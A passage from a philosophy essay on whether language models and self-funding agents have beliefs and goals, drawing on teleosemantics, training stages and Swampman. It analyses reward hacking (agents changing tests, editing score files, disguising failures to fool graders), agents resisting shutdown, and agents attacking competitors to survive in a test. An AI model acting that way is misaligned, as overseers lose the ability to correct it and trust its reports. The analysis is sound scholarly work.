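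The errors in the second market are a by-product, like the deeper sound of the stronger heart. Selection favoured short answers, and errors came with them because the model calculates better when it writes out its working. The surviving prompts may have the function of keeping answers short, but not of making them wrong. In a comparison without selection, where two randomly chosen agents disappeared each round, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out that rewording alone tends to produce more careful prompts.

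The experimenters didn't tell the agents the rules of their market, their balances or whether their answers were right, so that no agent could plan for the market. Selection worked anyway, and the prompts may have acquired functions there. But because no agent had any information about its supply of money, none acquired a way of keeping track of it.

### Whether simulated stakes are real

Khepera's battery and the agents' currency were only numbers, but running out of a simulated resource can still be a real loss. Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery to save time, because the real one lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, which would have stretched the experiment to about six years. A cable supplied the robot with electricity throughout, so an empty simulated battery did the robot no harm. But it ended the network's turn, and a network with a low score left few descendants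 or none. In Avida the resource itself was real, since the programs shared the processing time of actual computers.

The selected-effects account requires real selection, but the charge that runs out can be either electricity in a battery or a number in a computer. The difference may affect what the robot's signals represent, however. Khepera's network did well in the past because its activity matched the stored number, never because it matched the charge in a physical battery. On Millikan's theory, the signal that sent the robot back to the patch should therefore mean something like "the simulated charge is low".

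Someone who thinks goals require precariousness will care more about the cable. No failure endangered the robot, and each network was only a list of numbers that the experimenters could have saved and restored. To satisfy this critic, a machine would have to need something to continue existing, and it would have to be possible for the machine to fail to get it.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

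Some developers have tried to build such machines by making agents earn the money that keeps them running, much as Dennett's survival robot had to find its own energy. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, count an agent as self-funding when

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of its model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

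According to Bankless, a publication about digital currencies, a developer known as Sigil announced one such system, Conway Research's *Automaton*, on 17 February 2026. The software runs an agent that has its own digital wallet and sees its balance on every turn. When money runs low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. A successful agent can rent another server, fund the wallet of a "child" agent and write the child's first instructions.

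People set this rule and can suspend it, although Conway Research says of the arrangement, "This is not a punishment. It is physics." The agents run on Conway's servers, and the software includes a command that lets an agent's creator add money to its account. The creator also writes the first agent's instructions and can inspect every change it makes to itself. Qu and colleagues point out that if a self-funding agent still depends on a particular server, shutting down that server can disable it, however much money it has.

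A rule can create functions even if someone has the power to suspend it. A farmer who culls cows that kick could spare one of them, but if she spared them all, kicking would no longer affect which cows bred. Something like this happened in the best-documented trial of self-funding agents.

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, gave six agents a budget, internet access and no assigned task, and treated running out of money as death. One agent spent most of its daily budget on waking every five minutes and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. No agent earned enough to keep going from a starting balance of $600, so on 9 May 2026 the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays one agent had published, the first money any of them had earned on its own.

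There was no selection among the agents, because the researchers replaced death with an allowance and didn't copy successful agents. There may have been some selection within each agent. The agents kept written policies, which a background process revised when the same lesson recurred, and a policy might have lasted because it saved money. But a language model picked which lessons to keep, so a policy could also have lasted because it sounded sensible.

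Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, includes both death and reproduction. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent there could produce two offspring once the tokens it had issued were valued at 500,000 in total, and agents that performed badly disappeared. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites a study that recorded survival, extinction and growing differences among descendants.

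Holders of the parent's tokens voted on its offspring's traits and purposes. Those votes give a new agent attributed functions, as a designer's plans would. A trait would acquire a normal function only if later agents had it because it had helped earlier ones succeed. Token buyers may also respond to publicity, as the farmer responded to names, and it would take careful study to separate the effects of publicity from the effects of the agents' behavior.

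So far, these histories are short. On a platform called build or die, an agent dies when it stops earning enough to cover its costs. In April 2026, the platform's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* reported that the eight highest-spending public agents had spent a total of $51.73 over 3,268 wake-ups, or about 1.6 cents per wake-up. Qu and colleagues note that existing tests mostly give agents one isolated task at a time, so there is little evidence about whether an agent can support itself for long.

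### What the market selects in commercial models

Companies keep, copy and retire their models partly according to how much people use them and how much money the models earn. They run popular models on many computers and eventually retire unpopular ones. The models need computing capacity, which is limited, and a model's answers influence how much of it the company provides. A model usually gets no information about any of this while it is answering a question.

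Market selection is a weak way to give functions to a model's parts. Copies of one model are normally identical, so there is no variation among them to select on. Rival models differ in so many ways at once that a choice between two rarely depends on one component. A company may also train its next model from new random weights, so that the new model inherits data and methods but no parts. Market selection could still explain some broad features, such as politeness, if companies keep them from one model to the next because customers like them, but the fine structure inside a model owes far more to training.

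Drexler argues that AI development does not select for autonomous survival. Training favours weights that perform tasks well, researchers keep designs that learn efficiently, and companies keep systems that people find useful. An organism has to maintain itself or its genes disappear, but an AI system can persist without doing anything, because people can store it, copy it and start it when they need it. Drexler claims that survival goals do not arise by default, though he accepts that developers could build systems with such goals and that some ways of using AI might produce them.

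In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to favour AIs that are more accurate, cheaper or more self-preserving. Accuracy and low cost fit Drexler's account, because both make a system more useful. Self-preservation would spread only where a system's own efforts affected whether people kept it. For example, if companies hesitated to retire models that users had grown attached to, a tendency to encourage attachment could spread without anyone intending it, because it kept models in service.

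Drexler's argument gives good reason to doubt that commercial models meet the strong form of the constraint, if that form requires a function to help maintain the individual system. The argument is weaker if the function can instead help a design persist. A high milk yield makes a cow less fit for the wild, but it is why farmers preserve her breed. Usefulness could preserve a model's design in the same way. Defenders of the strong form already need to allow something like this to explain the worker bee's sting.

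### Whether training or deployment sets the normal conditions

A model is usually trained in one environment and used in another. When people first use it, its normal conditions are those of its training. Deployment changes them only once what happens there affects which processing survives.

When Khepera's network circled in the dark, it wasn't malfunctioning, because its ancestors had all succeeded with the lamps on. If someone moved it to a robot with a real battery that lasted 40 minutes, and it still returned at a tenth of full charge, it would have four minutes to spare instead of two seconds and would waste time on unnecessary trips. It would be working as before, but in unfamiliar conditions. If the robot's owner then evolved the network further by copying versions that timed their return better, the real battery would gradually become part of its normal conditions, and its signals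 would come to be about real charge.

Dairy cattle went through a similar change, since their recent ancestors succeeded on farms rather than in the wild. A commercial model, like the network that picked out urgent emails, goes through this change only if the company keeps adjusting the weights based on the results of use.

### Self-preserving behaviour in tests

Some models act to preserve themselves in tests, but this does not show that their processing has a survival function. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put models in a simulated world where moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and agents with none left disappeared. When energy was scarce, some agents put their own survival ahead of assigned tasks and attacked competitors. But the reason was not that earlier models had survived by attacking. The agents may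 have been imitating the people and characters in their training data, which is how Drexler explains much survival-oriented behaviour. In other tests, models may preserve themselves to finish an assigned task, which they cannot do if someone switches them off. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats this kind of self-preservation as necessary only given an end that people have imposed, as they impose a purpose on a bed.

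### The cases compared

| Case | Can its supply run out? | Do its actions change the supply? | Does it receive information about the supply? | Does failure remove it or its design, and success keep or copy it? | Has this happened often enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera's networks | Yes, a simulated battery | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to a score that depended partly on survival | Yes, over 240 generations |
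| Avida programs | Yes, processing time | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, over thousands of generations |
| Agents in the arithmetic market | Yes, simulated currency | Yes | No | Yes, through their prompts | Probably, for answer length and accuracy |
| OpenLife agents | Yes, until the basic income | Yes, but they earned almost nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Automaton agents | Yes, unless someone adds money | Yes | Yes | Yes, by design | Not yet shown |
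| Commercial language models | Yes, computing capacity | Yes, by being useful | Not usually | Partly, since a successor may inherit no weights | Not for most components |

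## What beliefs and goals the constraint lets us attribute to language models

If training can create normal functions, what a language model's states are supposed to do depends on what its training rewarded. Companies now usually train a model in three stages, and each stage rewards something different.

### What each stage of training rewards

In the first stage, pre-training, a network learns to predict text. A computer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives every possible next token a probability. If the token that actually comes next had a probability of p, the loss is

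−ln p

Suppose the text reads "The capital of Texas is Austin". A network that gives "Austin" a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.61 on that word, and one that gives it 0.8 has a loss of about 0.22. Gradient descent strengthens whatever made "Austin" more likely, and it would have done the same for "Houston" if the text had read "The capital of Texas is Houston". The loss depends on what someone wrote, whether or not it is true.

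In the second stage, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes it, people rank several answers to the same prompt by standards such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This stage rewards answers that people would approve of, as far as the reward model can predict their approval.

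The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks, often ones a computer can check. The model might write a program and get a reward of 1 if the program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. On longer tasks it may search files, run commands and read the results many times before it gets any reward. Success now depends partly on what happens when the program runs, not only on what people write or think.

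### Two conditions for being about the world

Some people credit language models' performance to humanlike abilities and others to shallow pattern matching. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) traces such disputes to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. One is over whether a system that has only ever received text can have states that are about anything other than text.

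In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more symbols. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a similar case, in which a very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. The octopus may write fluently about coconuts without ever having encountered one, so one might conclude that its messages mean something only to the islanders.

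Coelho Mollo and Millière resist this conclusion. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions from teleosemantics. A system's internal states are about something in the world if:

1. They carry information about it, through a suitable causal connection.
2. They have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying this information.

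Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read what others say. Text reaches a model through a similar chain, which begins with people who did encounter the things they wrote about. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that models differ substantially from people in depending on such chains for everything.

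The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish two kinds of function. A model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and the text alone determines whether it succeeds. An ultimate function is something broader that the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. They define ultimate functions as goals that the model is "tasked with achieving", which could include goals that a developer merely has in mind, but under the teleological constraint an ultimate function counts only if training selected for it.

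The second stage of training is the main candidate for a selection history that could ground beliefs in language models. If people reward true answers, the internal states that help produce them tend to stay. A false answer is then a failure by a standard that depends on the world. The model does not have to be right most of the time, any more than vervet monkeys do when they give the eagle call.

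Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training may be enough in some narrow domains. Othello-GPT is a small network that researchers trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that correspond to the positions of the pieces, apparently because tracking the board is an efficient way to predict legal moves.

They also suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. In one experiment, researchers showed a model the names of some colours and the numbers computers use to display them, and the model worked out the numbers for other colours without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as learning because some researchers liken it to gradient descent inside a single run. Millikan's derived functions may offer a safer explanation. If training gave the model the function of continuing whatever pattern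 a prompt sets, then a prompt about colours gives it the more specific function of matching colours to numbers, just as a green leaf gives a chameleon's skin the function of turning green.

On this account, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor enough for beliefs and goals. SayCan, for example, is a robot that uses a language model to break an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Whether the robot fetched the apple had no effect on the language model's weights, so its success could not give the model's states a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that change the world in the right way.

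Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that fine-tuning is a relatively marginal procedure. Pre-training produces most of a model's abilities, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether the model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how well a system performs is separate from whether its states have content. They are right, because a frog's signal has content although the frog can do very little. But they also need to show that fine-tuning affects the states in question. A feature built in pre-training may pass through fine-tuning almost unchanged. It could still acquire a new function if the updates would have altered it had it led to false answers, just as selection maintains a heart without changing it. Only experiments on the training process could establish whether this is true of a particular feature.

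### What a feature for Texas is about

These arguments can be applied to a 2025 experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it does with "Austin". Between the word "Dallas" and the answer, they found patterns of internal activity, called features, that correspond to Texas. When they replaced these with features that correspond to California, the model answered "Sacramento".

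The Texas feature therefore has a causal role inside the model. But the experiment doesn't show whether the feature is about Texas, about how people use the word "Texas", or about what people believe about Texas. These usually agree, so we need a case in which they differ. Suppose that an old atlas had put Dallas in Oklahoma and almost every later writer had copied the mistake. Pre-training would then have connected "Dallas" to the model's Oklahoma feature. That connection is an error if these features represent geography, but correct if they represent how words occur together.

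*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, favours the second reading of pre-trained models. It argues that current models have serious difficulty meeting the selection condition, and that features in a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics. The atlas supports this view, because pre-training would have rewarded the connection to Oklahoma just as strongly as it rewarded the connection to Texas.

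Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that prediction sometimes favours states that track whatever produced the text. People have countless ways of saying or implying that Dallas is in Texas, and one feature that stands for Texas helps to predict all of them. It is therefore reasonable to expect a Texas feature, but this does not settle what the feature is about, because in the atlas case one feature that stood for Oklahoma would have helped prediction just as much. Their argument works better for Othello-GPT. The moves determine the position on the board whatever the players believe about it, so no widespread mistake could have made the records wrong about the board.

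According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a fine-tuned model's features represent the human beliefs expressed in texts and in people's judgements of the model's answers. If the people who ranked the answers had also trusted the atlas, they would have rewarded "Oklahoma", and training would have favoured the mistake, as with the mislabelled red pandas.

Still, a similar argument would have an implausible result for people. Suppose a teacher who has never been to Texas marks a pupil's geography work according to his own beliefs. We don't conclude that what she learns is about his beliefs. One difference is that she may later drive to Dallas, and she will get there only if her belief fits the roads. A chatbot whose only feedback is approval never faces such a test. The difference is smaller if the people who judge its answers check them against maps or measurements, because the rewards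 they give then depend on the world and not just on what they already thought.

The gap might close if the third stage of training included the right tasks. Suppose an agent plans deliveries and gets a reward only when the parcels arrive. If it sends a parcel for Dallas to Oklahoma, it gets no reward, whatever anyone believes about where Dallas is. A Texas feature that survived this training would have done so because it matched the actual location of Dallas. But training may support different content in different parts of a model. Software tests can give a model's states functions that involve programs, while its features for cities still depend on what people write and approve.

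*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system may not need states about the world to deal with it competently, and that the same may be true of understanding. If so, we could say that a model understands geography while denying that its features are about places. Someone who accepts teleosemantics for beliefs would still have to deny that the model has beliefs about those places.

### Whether raters lend the model their connection to the world

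Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves genuine selection but asks what success in training depends on. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so its success depends on the same world that its signals are about. A language model succeeds by producing suitable text. Human raters do apply standards of factual accuracy, but only the raters are in contact with the world, and the model receives just a score for its text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from that of the raters.

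Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words such as "heavy", "outside" and "storm" soon changes, because gravity is weaker, going outside without protection is lethal, and dust storms have replaced rain. The model keeps suggesting a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on what the settlers write. He compares the model to an accurate map of Earth that is connected to nothing on Mars.

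The same could happen to the Texas feature. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, the model would continue to answer "Austin" until it was given the news. A sailor who had spent the year at sea would make the same mistake, and her belief would be false because it was still about Texas. So a state can represent the world even when it is out of date. Cojocariu also points out that a frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas a model's states don't depend on whether the things people write about are present. This distinguishes them from perception, but not from beliefs about absent things.

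His point about borrowing is more persuasive. Human involvement in selection is not a problem in itself, as the breeder's rat-catching dogs showed. But the dogs smelled actual rats, whereas a chatbot in the second stage of training receives only sentences and scores. If the raters had lived in a computer simulation and described it as the real world, the chatbot's training could have been exactly the same.

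The third stage weakens this objection too. A program's crash is an event in a computer, and it would lead to a low reward whatever anyone had said about the program. Cojocariu might reply that the agent learns of the crash only through more text, but a person can also learn of a distant fire only through a phone call.

Apart from the question of functions, he also disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about grounding, the connection between a mind and its world. He holds that organisms achieve it through experience. A child has already seen, heard and stroked cats before the word "cat" comes to stand for them, and he thinks no amount of skill with words can supply that experience afterwards. If he is right, a machine could have any number of normal functions and still lack this connection. Grounding would then be a further condition on minds, which the teleological constraint neither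 includes nor rules out.

### Maps inside the model

Another proposal bases content on structural correspondence, a match between the relations among a model's internal states and the relations among things in the world. Suppose f pairs each feature with a city. There is a correspondence if, for any two features a and b,

a stands in relation R to b if and only if f(a) stands in relation S to f(b)

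R might be the relation "lies further along a certain direction in the network's activity", and S the relation "lies further north". A map represents Texas partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground.

Researchers have found many such correspondences. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe tests from 2021 in which researchers used language models' internal representations to predict the coordinates of cities and countries, and whether two countries shared a border. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and more accurate for larger models. The arrangement of colour words in some models resembles the arrangement of the colours themselves. Simple mappings also exist between the internal spaces of models that learned only from text and those of models that learned only from images. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also argues that language models represent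 the world, citing evidence that their internal states carry information about it and match its structure.

A match alone isn't enough for representation, because matches are too easy to find. If we pair three cups in a row on a shelf, from left to right, with Dallas, Austin and Houston, then one cup is further left than another exactly when its city is further north. But the cups don't represent Texas, and we could just as well have paired them with three kings in order of their reigns.

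The cups would be different if someone used them to plan a journey and succeeded because the order was right. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* therefore requires that a model exploit the correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. Researchers could test this for the cities by moving Austin's feature north of Dallas's in the model's internal arrangement. If the model then gave wrong directions between the two cities but still answered correctly about Austin's music and universities, its directions would plausibly depend on the arrangement. The Texas experiment is less specific because the researchers swapped whole features without testing any spatial relation between them.

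Exploitation still leaves the problem that the model's task may be purely linguistic. If its only job is to predict the word "south", a match with the order of words in travel guides explains its success as well as a match with Texas does. The same paper treats this as the main challenge and concludes that representation of the world by text-based models is a "live empirical possibility". That seems right, and it means that correspondence does not replace the question about selection, because we still need to know the model's task before we can say which of its many correspondences matters.

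### Sentences that mean something without a thinker

Grindrod gives a reason not to infer, as people often do, that a model believes its sentences just because they are true. He argues that the model's outputs can be meaningful even if it has no thoughts, because words get their meaning from an existing language, not from the mental states of whoever produces them on a particular occasion. One theory he applies is Millikan's, on which words have their own functions. People keep using the word "Austin" because earlier uses directed listeners' attention to Austin, and a model that produces the word is reproducing one with that history.

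The claim is plausible. If a parrot has learned to say "the door is open", its sentence is false when the door is shut, even though the parrot has no opinion about the door. The sentence gets its meaning from selection among speakers and listeners, not from anything in the parrot. Similarly, "Austin is the capital of Texas" can be true when a model produces it, even if no state of the model has that content. Grindrod's argument therefore supports the common practice of calling a chatbot's answers true or false, but not the claim that the chatbot has beliefs.

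Internal states with content would not be enough for beliefs either. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not attributing understanding or knowledge to language models. They compare the models' states to nerve cells in the visual cortex that represent edges, though nobody thinks a nerve cell knows anything about edges. A belief also has to combine with goals to guide what its owner does, and on Papineau's account, a system without ends has no beliefs at all. Whether a model has beliefs about Texas therefore depends partly on whether it has goals. The evidence that a model's states combine with goals to guide action is thinner. Goldstein and Levinstein note that most of their case for minds in language models concerns representations and not dispositions to act.

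We could also attribute the wrong contents to a model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because models have unusual training histories, their states may divide up the world in ways that match no human concept. The feature we call "Texas" might respond to a mixture of the place, its cooking and a style of storytelling. It would then be misleading to say that the model believes something about Texas, even if the feature is about something in the world.

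### Why predicting words gives a system no goals

On Butlin's 2022 account, a system can have goals only if it has learned from the consequences of its outputs, so a system that has learned only to predict the next word has none. During pre-training, its predictions have no effect on what comes next, because the next word is already in the file. Suppose a network learns to predict moves from records of chess games between beginners. In a position where beginners usually blunder, its training rewards it for predicting the blunder, even though that move loses the game.

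When someone uses the network to play, each move it produces does affect the position it faces next, but this effect played no part in its training. In this respect it resembles the supervised copy of the lever-pulling robot. If copying can pass on functions, some of the network's habits may have the functions they had for human writers. A habit of asking a clarifying question, for example, might have the function of getting information. On Butlin's account, this would still not amount to a goal.

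The second stage is harder to classify. If a whole answer counts as one output, and the reward follows at once, the model resembles the slot-machine player that Butlin excludes. But if each token counts as an output, early tokens can matter because of what they make possible later. For example, an answer that starts by listing the facts may end better than one that starts with a guess, and training would then favour the list because of how the answer ends. Whether the account attributes goals to the model therefore depends on how we divide up its behaviour, which is awkward because the account is supposed to make goals independent of the observer.

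### What changes with long tasks

The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and can start either by reading the error log or by editing the code straight away. At first it does each half the time. Its repairs pass the tests 60% of the time when it has read the log and 20% of the time when it hasn't, so its average reward is

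0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

A common training method compares the reward from each attempt with this average, and makes the steps in the attempt more likely if the reward was higher and less likely if it was lower. Attempts that start with the log score 0.2 above average, and the others score 0.2 below. The agent therefore learns to read the log first, although reading it earns no reward directly. Like opening the door for the robot, reading the log has become valuable for what it leads to. The agent has a goal in Butlin's minimal sense, and the states that carry information about what is wrong with the program can now get their contents from helping it achieve that goal.

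Agents also do tasks that were not in their training. A user may ask an agent to help plan a wedding in a particular village, and no earlier success could give the agent that specific function. But if training gave the agent the function of carrying out its instructions, then the user's request gives it the derived function of helping to plan this wedding. This is more than an attributed function, because the agent's responsiveness to requests has its own selection history.

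It is less clear what has the goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this problem for the representational contents of agents that combine a language model with tools, stored notes and other programs. The same weights may be used to plan a wedding in one conversation and repair a program in another, so it would be odd to say that the weights have both goals. It seems more accurate to attribute each goal to a particular run of the whole system, for as long as its instructions and notes keep directing it. The underlying model would then have only a more general disposition to take on such goals.

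### The task, the reward or the grader's approval

An agent that repairs programs might have the goal of making them work, getting a high reward, or satisfying the grader (the person or program that judges its work). If the agent changes the tests so that a broken program passes, it can get a high reward and satisfy the grader without making the program work.

A developer's intention to train an agent to make programs work gives the agent only an attributed function. To identify the agent's goal, we have to look at which attempts training rewarded. If it rewarded only real repairs, the agent's habits persist because they mended programs, and mending programs is a good candidate for its goal. The reward explains why the habits persisted, but the habits need not be for getting reward. Similarly, Amelia's desire is for water, even if learning preserved it because drinking was rewarding.

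The case that the agent's goal is reward is stronger if the agent has succeeded in very different ways. Suppose it sometimes fixed the program, sometimes changed the tests and sometimes edited the file that stored its score, and that training rewarded all three. These successes have only the high score in common. Papineau's reply about the kimu applies here, since a state with many uses means whatever made all of them succeed. If one internal state guided the agent to each of these methods, that state's function would plausibly be to obtain a high score.

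Where the grader makes mistakes, its approval can become the agent's goal. For example, an honest repair might succeed 60% of the time on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, while the grader accepts a disguised failure 30% of the time on both. Training then favours honest repairs on easy tasks and disguises on hard ones. On hard tasks, the developer has trained the agent to convince the grader, though she may think she has trained it to mend programs, much as the farmer may breed cows that kick only when she is away. The agent may therefore have different goals in different circumstances, depending on what succeeded there.

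If every rewarded attempt both fixed the program and satisfied the grader, the agent's history may not determine which of the two is its goal. The frog's signal is indeterminate in the same way. Engineers could give further copies of the agent a more definite goal by training them on tasks where fixing the program and satisfying the grader require different actions. Testing the original agent on such tasks would show how it behaves in new conditions, but would not by itself add to the history that determines its goal.

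### Which attributions survive the strong form

None of these goals concerns the agent's own upkeep. Nothing wears out or runs short inside the agent when a repair fails, and the computer that runs it needs the same electricity either way. The strong form therefore excludes the goal of repairing programs, even if the agent pursues it skilfully for days.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's wording of their second condition comes close to the strong form. In their later post, they say that a state must have been selected because the information it carried helped the system persist or reproduce. But their argument about fine-tuning concerns states that persist because they improve the answers. This is a different condition, because a feature can survive training even if developers delete the model the next day. If we read the second condition literally, a chatbot's states would meet it only if accurate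 answers helped keep the chatbot, or later copies of it, in use.

A goal of staying in operation could satisfy the weak form but not the strong one. If an agent is rewarded only for finishing its tasks, and someone sometimes switches it off before it finishes, training may favour steps that prevent the shutdown. The agent would then have the goal of staying on, but only as a means of finishing its tasks. The goal would satisfy the strong form only if those steps existed because they kept the agent or its design going, as might happen among agents that pay for their own computing.

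The table assumes that gradient descent can create normal functions. "Permitted" means only that the constraint does not rule out the attribution, since a belief or goal needs more than a normal function. The last column applies the strict version of the strong form, which requires the function to serve the system's own survival or upkeep.

| Attribution | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| A pre-trained model represents which words tend to occur together | Permitted | Excluded |
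| Othello-GPT represents the position on the board | Permitted, if prediction selected for tracking the board | Excluded |
| A chatbot's feature represents Texas, and not just what people write or believe about it | Disputed, and more plausible if its training included checks against the world | Excluded |
| A next-word predictor believes that Austin is the capital of Texas | Excluded on Papineau's account, because it has no goals for the belief to serve | Excluded |
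| A next-word predictor wants to predict the next word | The function is permitted, but Butlin's account excludes the goal | Excluded |
| An agent believes that a program contains a certain error | Permitted, if the state guides its repairs and training kept it for doing so | Excluded |
| An agent wants to make a program work | Permitted, if training rewarded real repairs | Excluded |
| An agent wants a high reward | Permitted, if a high score is all that its rewarded methods had in common | Excluded |
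| An agent wants the grader's approval | Permitted, if training rewarded work that only seemed good | Excluded |
| An agent wants to stay in operation | Permitted, if staying on helped it to earn rewards | Permitted only if the behaviour exists because it helped to keep the agent going |

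## Whether a mind needs the right history

If an agent's goals depend on which of its attempts training rewarded, another agent that works in exactly the same way but has a different past could have different goals, or none. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of its author's colleagues, who want to explain the mind in natural terms but do not accept teleosemantics. Their main reason was a thought experiment about a man with no past.

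### Swampman

Donald Davidson published the Swampman thought experiment in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson thought the replica could not recognize his friends, because it had never met them, and he did not see how it could mean anything by the sounds it made or have any thoughts.

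Ruth Millikan had described a similar accidental double in 1984, and she too denied that it would have beliefs or hopes. In *On Swampkinds*, she explains that her reasons differed from Davidson's. Davidson was concerned that Swampman has no personal past in which he could have learned words or met the things he seems to talk about. Millikan was more concerned that he has no evolutionary past. None of his organs has a normal function, because no earlier organs did anything that explains why he has them. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. So nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, and she concludes that he does not think at all.

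Millikan argues that the dispute over Swampman is about more than the word "thinking", because no science could cover both people and Swampman unless it covered every physical object. We can learn about people in general by studying a few of them, because people inherit copies of genes from a common pool. We can also learn about Swampman by studying Davidson, because they have the same internal structure, but only this coincidental match connects Swampman with the rest of humanity. Possible accidental creatures also form a continuous series, each differing from the next by a molecule, that extends to starfish and the Eiffel Tower.

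This is a good reason to leave Swampman out of human psychology, but a weaker reason to deny that he has beliefs. An engineer can use the same theory to predict how much weight a footbridge and a fallen tree can each hold, even though the tree fell across the stream by accident.

Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman thinks. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" does not move with the level of fuel. Calling the gauge broken would be a mistake, because nothing designed it to measure fuel. Dretske thinks we make the same mistake when we say that Swampman thinks. His example is convincing about malfunction, but unlike the gauge, which does nothing useful, Swampman's inner states guide him to the kitchen when he is thirsty. The encyclopedia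 adds that many philosophers think consciousness depends only on a person's present physical state. If they are right, it can seem to Swampman that he is seeing something red, and that state presumably already has content.

### Why an imaginary man may not matter

In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau compares belief with water. People identified water as the clear, drinkable liquid around them, and chemists later discovered that this liquid is H₂O. Their discovery concerned the actual world, so an imaginary world where another substance, XYZ, looks and tastes the same does not refute it. Similarly, people identify beliefs by their role in guiding action, and according to teleosemantics, the states that actually fill this role have a history of selection. This claim also concerns the actual world, so an imaginary man in whom other states fill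 the role is not a counterexample.

Papineau once argued that a good theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. He changed his mind when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill swamp people for meat. Papineau first answered that they might still be conscious, but Sundt-Ohlsen replied that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Papineau now thinks we care about the role of belief, whatever fills it. His theory lets him say that Swampman would have beliefs, if "belief" in an imaginary world means whatever fills the role there.

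Papineau's defence works only while the counterexamples are imaginary. He accepts that if there were plenty of actual swamp people, beliefs would not have turned out to be selected states. Machines are actual, so if engineers built many whose states filled the role of belief without any history of selection, teleosemanticists could not dismiss them as they dismiss Swampman. Trained networks are not counterexamples if training counts as selection, but they could be if only natural selection counts. Either way, anyone who defends the teleological constraint as Papineau does cannot also use it to decide in advance that a machine without the right history has no beliefs, because such a machine would be evidence against the constraint.

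*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes Nicholas Shea's view that Swampman's states have no settled content when he first appears but can acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. If he finds the tap and drinks, for example, that success helps to explain why the same state sends him there again. This view is more plausible than denying him thoughts for the rest of his life, but it implies that he has no belief when he first walks to the tap and has one when he later makes the same trip for the same internal reasons.

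### Networks copied, distilled and made by chance

*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post about AI safety, mostly accepts that Swampman's thoughts refer to nothing, on the grounds that his existence would take a "thermodynamic miracle". But exact duplicates of a neural network are ordinary, since anyone with the network's file can copy it.

Suppose a company copies a trained network's weights to a thousand computers because the network answers questions well. Each copy has its features because the original had them, and exists because those features worked. Millikan requires both for a direct function, so the copies inherit whatever functions the original's parts had. They have these functions before they answer any questions, just as a kitten's eyes have the function of seeing before they first open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy specifies that no machine copied Swampman from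 Davidson, because a copy would owe its structure to Davidson's past.

In distillation, engineers train a second network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a first, the teacher. The student does not receive the teacher's weights. Suppose the teacher multiplies its input by a single weight of 3, while the student multiplies by one weight and then by another. Training might leave the student with weights of 1.5 and 2. It then produces the same outputs as the teacher, but neither of its weights is a copy of anything in the teacher.

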